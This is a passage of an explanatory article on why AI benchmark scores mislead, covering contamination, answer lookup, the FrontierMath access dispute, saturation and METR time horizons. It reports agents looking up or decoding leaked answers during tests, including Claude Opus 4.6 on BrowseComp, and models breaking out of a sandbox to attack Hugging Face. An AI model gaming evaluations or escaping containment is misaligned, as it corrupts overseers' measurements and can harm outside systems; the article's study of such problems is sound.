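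Falls of this size look like overfitting, but in that case the newest models should have fallen furthest, since they came from the longest history of tuning. Instead, they fell slightly less. On ImageNet the results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test therefore corresponded to slightly more than one point on the new one, and to about 1.7 points in the case of CIFAR-10. The order of the models hardly changed, so ImageNet was a good way to pick the best model. But predicting that model's accuracy on similar photographs from its ImageNet score gave an error of more than ten points.

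Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. They built three test sets from the same pool of photographs, varying how many workers had agreed that each photograph showed the object. On the set where an average of 73% of workers had picked each photograph, accuracy fell by 11.8 points. At 85% it fell by 3.2, and at 93% it rose by 2.1. Scores therefore depend heavily on how people select the images. But workers picked the original photographs about 71% of the time, almost the same as in the hardest new set, so agreement among workers does not explain why the new images were harder. The experiment also could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

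Kaggle's data don't have this problem, because the company normally splits each test at random into a public and a private part. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions. In 29 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within 2 points either way, and centred on zero. The other five had obvious faults, such as a non-random split, a public test of 90 items, or data from only seven people. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), which reviews 15 years of the site, also found that public and private scores generally move together.

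In most of the largest competitions, the gaps were bigger than chance alone would produce, which suggests some wear. They were least consistent with chance among the top 10% of submissions. But the effect was usually less than 1 point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

The damage may have been so small because researchers already behave rather like the Ladder, taking notice of a score only when it clearly beats the previous best. Another possibility is that the models are too alike for selection to exploit much luck. Suppose two models each get about 80% of 10,000 items right. If their mistakes are unrelated, luck typically shifts the difference between their scores by 0.57 points. If they disagree on only 5% of the items, it shifts the difference by 0.22 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image models of the time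 were very similar, and showed in theory and experiment that this makes a test last longer. The evidence from ImageNet did not favour either explanation.

### Why language models may be different

In these studies, information about the test set reached the model almost entirely through the score, which a person read before trying something else. Language models can also learn from test items directly if their training data is contaminated with them. Even a first score can then be wrong, and limiting the number of attempts doesn't help.

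On a test of 10,000 items, the random-answer attack needs about 40,000 submissions to reach 87%. The busiest accuracy competition in the Kaggle study received about 35,000 from all teams combined. A developer with its own copy of a test could run that many checks automatically without outsiders knowing. Ordinary tuning exploits luck far less efficiently than the attack, so this possibility is a reason for caution, not evidence that scores have been inflated this way.

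### Who holds the questions

One response is to keep the test private, but somebody still has to give the questions to the model, and the strongest commercial models run on servers that their developers control. The nonprofit ARC Prize faces this problem with its ARC-AGI benchmarks. The first two consist of puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. ARC Prize uses three levels of secrecy. Anyone can download the public tasks. The semi-private tasks pass through companies' servers when ARC Prize tests their models. The companies agree not to keep the data, but ARC Prize acknowledges that some may leak anyway. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private tasks, which it uses to decide its prize competition.

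ARC Prize also limits the feedback. It publishes the result of a single run, on which it spends at most $10,000, and tells companies not to use its evaluations as a development tool. It releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year and watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure.

That gap is hard to interpret because the sets were not equally difficult. In *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, ARC Prize reported that the public tasks seemed easier than the private ones, but could not tell whether the cause was contamination, overfitting, small samples or uneven difficulty. It now accepts a new score on the first version if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other, with the public score expected to be higher. The limit is 3 points for the second version, where the sets are better matched, and 15 points for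 the third, where the semi-private score is expected to be higher. The 3-point limit is strict for a semi-private set of 120 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, the score of a model with a true success rate of 50% would differ from that rate by more than 3 points about half the time.

Secrecy also fails to protect a test whose private tasks closely resemble its public ones. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without mentioning ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched the numbers to the colours that ARC uses, which strongly suggests that its training data contained plenty of ARC material. Chollet and colleagues believe this familiarity also helps models on the private tasks, but they could not measure by how much. Comparing public with private scores would not reveal the effect, since it would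 raise both, and the Kaggle method would miss it for the same reason.

### The dispute over FrontierMath

People argued about who had the answers to FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know that OpenAI was paying for them. Epoch AI's contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's role, and Epoch AI received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Even then, Epoch AI did not explain what OpenAI could see.

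Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had all the questions, and all the solutions except those to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with contributors. In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it said there was a verbal agreement not to use the material in training.

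A company that promises not to train on the problems but holds the answers can still score its own models as often as it likes and keep the version that does best. The bound for fixed models does not cover this kind of reuse. There is no evidence here that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not check, which is why the held-out problems matter.

Epoch AI has since compared the two groups. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, it reported these results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro:

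| Part of FrontierMath | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (290 problems) | 52% solved | 42% solved |
| Tier 4, the hardest (48 problems) | 25% solved | 55% solved |

Neither difference is statistically significant. The first is in the direction we would expect if access helped, but only 53 problems in those tiers had held-out solutions, so the margin of error is about 15 points either way. OpenAI also had the questions for those 53 and could in principle have worked out the answers. In Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld both questions and answers for 20 problems, and the model did better on those. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed the same pattern, with five of the eight problems it solved being held out, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

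These results show no sign of a large advantage from access, but an advantage of 10 points could easily have gone undetected. Epoch AI would need about 160 held-out problems, compared with the other 237, for a gap of that size to reach statistical significance. Faulty problems may also have made the comparison less reliable, since Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the benchmark in June 2026.

Epoch AI has chosen different terms for a newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose questions mathematicians have not yet solved. No known solutions exist to leak, but the programs that check proposed solutions could still give one company an advantage. Epoch AI charges for access to these programs and promises to grant it uniformly, with no exclusive rights.

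## How do test answers reach a model, and how much do they raise its score?

A language model may have seen test answers in its training data, which is called contamination, or it may find them while taking the test, usually on the web, which is called answer lookup. Preventing one often doesn't prevent the other. For example, a model cannot have trained on a test that came out after its training ended, but Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that it can still look the test up.

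### How test items get into training data

Model developers train language models on much of the public web, which includes most benchmarks. Benchmark developers usually post their questions and answers on GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and datasets. People then copy the items into notebooks that reproduce a published result, or quote them in threads about a model's mistakes, according to *The benchmark leak* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) wanted training data free of test items for their translation experiment in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, but about 10% of their test items were already in the public data they had chosen.

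A test can leak even if nobody has posted it online. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) warns that companies may store the questions that evaluators send to their models and later train on them.

Many copies of test questions are inexact, because people translate and reword them, and developers now use language models to rephrase existing text as extra training data. In expert fields, the answers may have been public before anyone wrote the test. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. Even if the test never leaks, the model has probably been trained on the reports.

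Developers try to filter test items out of their training data, mostly by looking for long stretches of identical text. The filter for GPT-3 searched for matching runs of 13 words, and the one for GPT-4 searched for matching runs of 50 characters. Neither catches a test item that has been thoroughly reworded or translated.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how much such filters miss. They studied Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. For each test item, they found the training examples closest in meaning, then had another model judge whether learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the item. Every item in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one such match, as did 76% of a set of problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The best single filter removed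 6.5% of the Codeforces matches. All the filters together removed 11% of the Codeforces matches and only 0.6% of the MBPP matches. The data also contained about half of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, word for word, which the Olmo team has since corrected.

The MBPP result is less serious than it sounds. One of the matched tasks is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will include such a function. A programmer who learned it from a textbook would not be cheating. The match is a problem only if people take the score as evidence that the model can write programs unlike any it has seen.

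### Looking for traces of a leak

A developer can estimate how much contamination raised a model's score by searching the training data for text that overlaps with test items, then comparing the model's scores on items with and without a match. According to Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, the report on the Llama 3 models used this method to estimate that contamination might have added up to 8 points on one common-sense test and 14 on another. The search misses reworded copies, and the questions that people copy most may be easier or harder than the rest, which would skew the comparison. The method also requires the training data, which most companies keep secret, so outsiders usually have to take the developer's word. OpenAI said GPT-4's Codeforces result was free of contamination, but outside tests later cast doubt on that.

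A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's authors put in their files, asking developers not to train on any document that contains it. If a model can recite the code, it has almost certainly trained on a document containing it, though that document may only have been a page about the code. The model may have seen the questions even if it can't recite the code, because someone can quote a question in a forum without including the code. The tianpan.co post adds that most filtering software doesn't look for canary strings.

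Outsiders can sometimes prove contamination without seeing the training data. Suppose a benchmark file lists 1,000 questions in an arbitrary order. A tester can compute the probability that the model gives to the published order and to 999 random shuffles. Because the published order is arbitrary, it would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first if the model had not been trained on the file. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) reports that this kind of test works even when the file appeared only a few times in the training data.

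The method needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. It misses questions that entered the data one at a time or in a different order, and it may wrongly flag a model if the file groups its questions by topic. It also does not measure how many points the model gained. The 2023 paper found little contamination in four well-known models, but *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to models with 7 billion parameters and flagged all but one.

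The most direct way to measure how much test answers raise a model's score is to rebuild the test with new questions and see whether scores fall, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet.

### GSM1k, a twin for a school mathematics test

The best-known twin test is GSM1k, from the data company Scale AI. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8k, a popular test from 2021, and matched the two tests on the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.

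The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, than on GSM8k. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that gave the text of GSM8k a higher probability, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. But the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap, and even Phi-2, which lost 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems. A small gap for any one model could be due to chance, because with 1,205 questions luck alone can move a score of 70% by about 2.6 points either way.

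The result for the leading models does not prove that their training data was clean. Suppose a model can solve a share *a* of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random share *c*. Then

score = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*)

A model that could solve half the questions scores 65% instead of 50% if it has memorised 30% of the answers. With the same share memorised, a model that could solve 95% of the questions scores 96.5%, so the leak barely changes its score. Zhang and colleagues also lean towards this explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

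### Experiments that leak a test on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination more precisely by training models themselves and adding test questions to the data. Bordt and colleagues did this with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They added some questions 4 times, others 12 or 144 times, and kept 10,000 out entirely. These are the scores when each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing:

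| Model size | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Developers now usually train models on far more text than this, and the extra text makes models forget test questions they saw earlier. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) tested a model about the same size as the larger one, but trained on roughly seven times as much text per parameter. Seeing a question 4 times added about 1 point instead of 16, and seeing it 144 times added 19 instead of 43. Bordt and colleagues also put test questions into the training text of a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters. This raised its scores by 17 points on average, but most of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training.

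Larger models memorise more. Kocyigit and colleagues added translation tests to the training data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the tests raised the larger model's scores by up to 30 points, and on average by 2.5 times as much as the smaller model's. Scores on the following year's test, which they had not added, rose far less, so most of the gain was not real improvement. Adding only the original sentences or only the translations had little consistent effect. Copies spread throughout training raised the final scores more than copies added all at once.

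*The Contamination Paradox* offers a simple explanation for these differences. How much of a test a model memorises depends on the model's size and on how much memorising the test would reduce its training error. That reduction depends on the test's share of the training data. The effect on the largest commercial models is therefore uncertain, because they have far more room to memorise but also train on far more text, and the largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters.

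Experiments have given conflicting results on whether contamination also helps with questions that did not leak. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics that requires written solutions. Scores changed little with up to 10 copies but jumped at around 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero.

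Spiesberger and colleagues found the opposite with MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with reworded versions of half the MuSR questions. This raised scores on the half they had left out by 10 to 11 points in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models in the MATH experiment had at most 344 million parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, so memorising the text may have been all they could do, whereas a more capable model can also learn how the puzzles in a test work.

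The effect is probably smaller than 10 to 11 points for most tests. The researchers based the number of reworded copies on an estimate for MBPP, whose tasks are so elementary that similar ones are very common, and they found no MuSR questions in the Olmo data they searched. For Olmo 3, part of the difference also arose because the model without the copies got worse during training.

Still, if leaking half of a test can raise scores on the other half, leaking GSM8k may have raised scores on GSM1k as well. The more closely a new test resembles the original, the more of this gain will appear in both scores, and the less contamination a comparison between them will reveal. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore suggest also reporting scores on a different test of the same skill.

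Developers could estimate how much exposure to test answers raises their own models' scores. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes that they insert some test items into the training data at known rates, measure how much this raises the scores on those items, and use the result to correct the score on the whole test. Outsiders would have to trust the developer to do this properly.

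### Looking up answers during the test

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), also at Scale AI, studied answer lookup by testing three of Perplexity's search agents, which search the web and read pages before answering. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 expert questions, the agents found a copy of the test on Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, saw that the copy gave a different one, and submitted the copy's answer instead.

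In this study, blocking Hugging Face reduced performance by about 15%, but only on the questions for which the agents had found a copy. The US standards agency NIST cites the figure without that limit. A 15-point fall in accuracy on 3.4% of the questions lowers the overall score by only about half a point. Han and colleagues argue that even a difference this small can affect rankings on HLE, where the leading models' scores were often close. In their tests, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never opened a Hugging Face page.

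Blocking one site also misses answers on others. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such answers using six medical tests whose questions also appear on forums and exam-preparation sites. Their main agent found pages with the answer for almost a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, one of the older tests. Google's Gemini Deep Research did so for 60 of 100 questions from another old test. Wang and colleagues estimate that looking up answers raised scores by up to 4%, but that maximum is not very reliable because it comes from a set of 149 HLE questions, and the agent could find answers to only three of them.

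In March 2026 Anthropic reported a more elaborate case on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from, then looked for the encoded answers online and tried to decode them, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). Anthropic documented eighteen such attempts, two of which succeeded.

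The leaked answers raised the score only slightly. The *Claude Opus 4.6 system card*, Anthropic's report on the model, lists 11 problems that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the problems, the agents still solved 8, and the BrowseComp score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The smaller Sonnet 4.6 solved only 5 of its 11 again, according to its own system card, and its score fell by about half a point. It is still worrying that Opus 4.6 could find and decode answers that the test's creators had deliberately hidden.

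### New questions, and whether they are harder

Some benchmarks deal with contamination by continually adding new questions. LiveBench draws on recent material in several subjects, and LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests. Each question has a date, so evaluators can score a model using only questions newer than its training data.

Regularly replacing test questions is expensive because somebody has to write or collect new ones and check the answers every time. Each new batch also tends to be small. With 100 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Scores from different months aren't directly comparable, and a model with web access can look up a new question as soon as its answer is online.

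A model may do worse on new questions because they are harder. Suppose it solves 60% of January's contest problems and 45% of June's, and its training data ends in March. That data may have included some of January's solutions, but June's problems may also have been harder. A fairer comparison includes a second model of similar ability whose training data ends before January, so that both sets are new to it. If the second model's score also falls by 15 points, there is no sign of contamination. If it falls by 5, about 10 points of the first model's drop need an explanation other than difficulty.

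Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on GSM1k with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8k, and found almost no difference between their scores on the two tests. But those models solved so few problems that their scores would have barely differed even if one test had been harder, so the timed test with people is better evidence of how the tests compare in difficulty.

How questions are written can also create or hide a drop in scores after the date a model's training data ends. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues compared fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from source material with questions that a language model wrote from the same material. The two kinds gave very different patterns of scores before and after that date. The model-written questions showed no drop, even when they came from papers that the study had shown to be in the training data.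 A steady score therefore does not prove that the data is clean either.

A model may score lower on new questions, even equally hard ones, without having seen the old test's answers in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) presents 335 search questions that depend on little-known facts less than 90 days old. Agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on them than on BrowseComp, although people needed about as much effort for either test. Without web access, one model answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions within four attempts, while no model reached 2% on the new ones. The model may have seen some BrowseComp answers in training, but it could also have worked some out from general knowledge, which is useful outside the test too. In either case, a high BrowseComp score may overstate how well an agent finds information it doesn't already know.

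### Encrypted answers and blocked websites

Encrypting the answers takes little effort and keeps readable copies out of web crawls and search results, but anyone who runs the test needs the key. If the key is public, a capable agent can use it too, as happened with BrowseComp. One person can also defeat the encryption by posting a readable copy. Other users had uploaded the copies of HLE that Perplexity's agents found.

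Evaluators can also block websites that host the answers, but they have to know which ones, and they may block pages that an agent could legitimately use. Giving the agent a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web avoids most of these problems and makes results repeatable, but it no longer tests how the agent copes with the live web.

Reading the agent's search logs can catch lookups that get past the blocks, but not all of them. Anthropic's original checks missed 9 unintended solutions in Sonnet 4.6's best single-agent run on BrowseComp. Cutting off internet access is safer but can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Angulo and colleagues note that the testers had deliberately relaxed the safety settings, and that investigators disagree about whether the attack reached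 any answers.

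## What can a benchmark still tell us when scores near the maximum?

Even if no answers leak, a benchmark stops separating the best models once they all score near the maximum.

### Why the top of the scale is short

Suppose model A answers 480 of 500 questions correctly (96%) and model B answers 485 (97%). If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.96 × 0.04/500 + 0.97 × 0.03/500) = 1.16 points

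B's lead of 1 point is therefore 0.86 standard errors. If the models were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time. The test would need roughly 2,600 questions for a 1-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Both models answered the same questions, so the runs are not independent. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Say B solved 12 questions that A missed, and A solved 7 that B missed. If the models were equally good, each of those 19 questions would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7 would occur 36% of the time. The evidence for B would be strongest if it solved everything A did, plus 5 more. Five coin tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time, so even then B's lead would just miss the threshold.

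Pairing helps more when the models disagree on more questions. With 5,000 questions and the same rates, B would win 120 to 70, a lead of 3.6 standard errors with pairing, compared with 2.7 without it. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gives a real example in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). It ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks using two versions of its testing software. The margins of error around the two overall results overlapped almost completely, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 did significantly better with the older software.

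Better statistics cannot fully make up for a shortage of hard questions. Suppose an improvement triples a model's odds of solving a question, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure. A model that started at 50% would rise to 75%, a gain of more than 8 standard errors on 500 questions. One that started at 96% would rise only to 98.6%, a gain of 2.6 standard errors, because it could already solve most of the questions and had few left on which to improve.

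### When the answer key is wrong

The highest score a model can honestly earn may also be below 100%. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports a manual re-check of part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The annotators looked for the original source of each question and found errors in a non-negligible share of the questions. Correcting these errors automatically proved difficult, even with human notes on the type of error in each question.

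*HLE-Verified* (2026) sorts the faults in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert questions, by where they occur. A question may leave out a condition that the solver needs, or rest on a claim that later theory has overturned. The official answer may be wrong, incomplete or too vague to check. The written solution may also contain a fault, but this doesn't affect scores as long as the final answer is right.

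If a share *e* of the official answers is wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores 1 − *e*, so a higher score is a reason for suspicion. Suppose 20 of the 500 official answers in the earlier example are wrong. A perfect model would score 96%, the same as A. To reach 97%, B must have matched at least 5 of the wrong answers, perhaps because it had memorised the key or made the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

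Even a couple of faults matter on a small test. In January 2026, months before its larger revision of FrontierMath, Epoch AI found faults affecting scores on two of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part. Those two problems are worth about 4 points out of 100. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that one of the faults was in the grader, so Epoch AI could re-mark the old answers to that problem.

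Testing the questions on people before a benchmark comes out helps to find such faults. For ARC-AGI-2, the second set of grid puzzles from ARC Prize, Chollet and colleagues had between 2 and 10 members of the public try each task, and kept only tasks that at least two people solved. This is much harder to do for HLE, because few people can answer any given question.

### How long recent benchmarks lasted

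Several benchmarks were almost impossible for AI when they appeared, but scores approached the maximum within about a year and a half. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives both the early and the latest FrontierMath scores. The other early scores come from Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The latest Humanity's Last Exam score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the latest ARC scores come from two reviews by Zvi Mowshowitz from November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

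| Benchmark | Early score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% on the revised problems (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) and 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), November 2026 |
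| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | No launch score | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |

HLE is the only one of the four that still seems to have plenty of room for higher scores. But since some of its official answers are wrong, nobody can tell from the score alone how many of the remaining 26 points a model could earn. The test's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis.

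ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. A model's score depends heavily on the harness, the software that runs it on the benchmark. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

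In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* drew attention to how much scores can depend on the settings used. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the benchmark's games had been puzzling because the model had already solved a famous open problem in graph theory. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the next model's scores at six reasoning settings. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, where the "high" setting beat "max". The same games could therefore still measure the effect of extra reasoning with the Standard harness, but barely could with the adapter.

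The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score largely to the harness software. That is a little unfair, because people playing a game can remember what they were thinking a few moves ago, and a model that loses its earlier reasoning cannot. But the Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, since it gives every model the same interface. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

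### Which benchmarks last longer

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks that developers use or researchers often cite. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the models are bunched together well below that, they call it stagnated. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with its standard error:

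*S* = exp(−(gap/standard error)²)

A value near 1 means that chance could easily explain the gap. By this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with a value of at least 0.7. That count depends partly on how the researchers adjusted for test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. If the first and fifth models scored 97% and 96% on 500 questions, *S* would be 0.97 under this rule and 0.48 if every question counted. Switching between the two rules left the order of the benchmarks much the same but moved over 80% of them into a different category. The index also measures only how close the scores are to each other, so it can be high for a test on which scores have merely stagnated.

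A benchmark's age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although that difference alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index depends on the standard error, which is smaller when a test has more questions. That smaller error is also a real advantage of a larger test.

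Multiple-choice tests did no worse than tests with open-ended answers. Private tests did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four private tests, far too few to conclude that secrecy makes no difference. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as an example, but that example quickly went out of date, as the 95.8% score on ARC-AGI-2 shows.

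### How METR ran out of long tasks

METR's time horizons measure ability in hours instead of percentages, so they have no fixed maximum. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours. In a simple form, this is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

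Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, and *b* sets how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *b* is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that *h* describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it, which is usually much less.

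To find *h*, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including many that the model fails. METR had such tasks at first, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the models of March 2025 completed almost all tasks that took people less than 4 minutes, but fewer than 10% of those that took more than about 4 hours.

By January 2026 the best models could do so many of METR's tasks that METR expanded the set from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only 5 of those 31, and the other times were estimates. METR estimated a time horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 12.2. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, came out 2.5 months later with a horizon of about 12 hours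 and an interval from 5.3 to 66, but advises against taking the 12 hours literally.

The upper end of that interval was more than twice as long as any task in the set. METR (2026) explained in March that no task exceeded 30 hours and that the choice of curve had begun to affect the estimates. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve flatter, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves gave 50% horizons up to 35% shorter. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

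In November 2026 METR published results from an updated task set that includes far longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR also added tasks that need judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

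Adding longer tasks extends a benchmark's scale but does not make equal steps on it equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that, among those that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

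The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizon of any one model, but it still changes with the choice of tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) kept METR's tasks but varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete them. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. When METR changed the tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

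### Has the test failed, or have the models passed it?

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself. If a test is valid, a full score means that models have learned to do its tasks, and the natural next step is a harder test. But important differences between models may remain if the test is too easy to measure them or covers too little of the skill.

These two explanations predict different results outside the benchmark. If the models have mastered the skill, those that tie on the test should also do about equally well, and seldom fail, in other work that uses it. If the test is the problem, differences and failures will appear in that work.

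In mathematics, evidence from outside the benchmark mostly supports the view that high scores reflect mastery. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model that saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 had already helped to solve long-standing open problems. It could not have copied those solutions from a leaked answer key, because nobody had solved the problems before. Harder problems, including unsolved ones, are therefore a sensible replacement for Tier 4.

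*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on office tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons at 80% reliability. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap comes from the extrapolation and some from the messier work, so METR's measured horizons are not necessarily 33 times too long. But together with Hong's result, the gap suggests that a longer list of tidy, automatically graded tasks would miss much of what office work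 requires. A better replacement would include messy tasks and have people judge the results.

A saturated benchmark can still show whether a cheaper model now performs as well as more expensive ones, or whether an update has broken something. Evaluators can also measure more than the score, such as how many actions a model needs. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

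## How can a developer climb a leaderboard without a better model?

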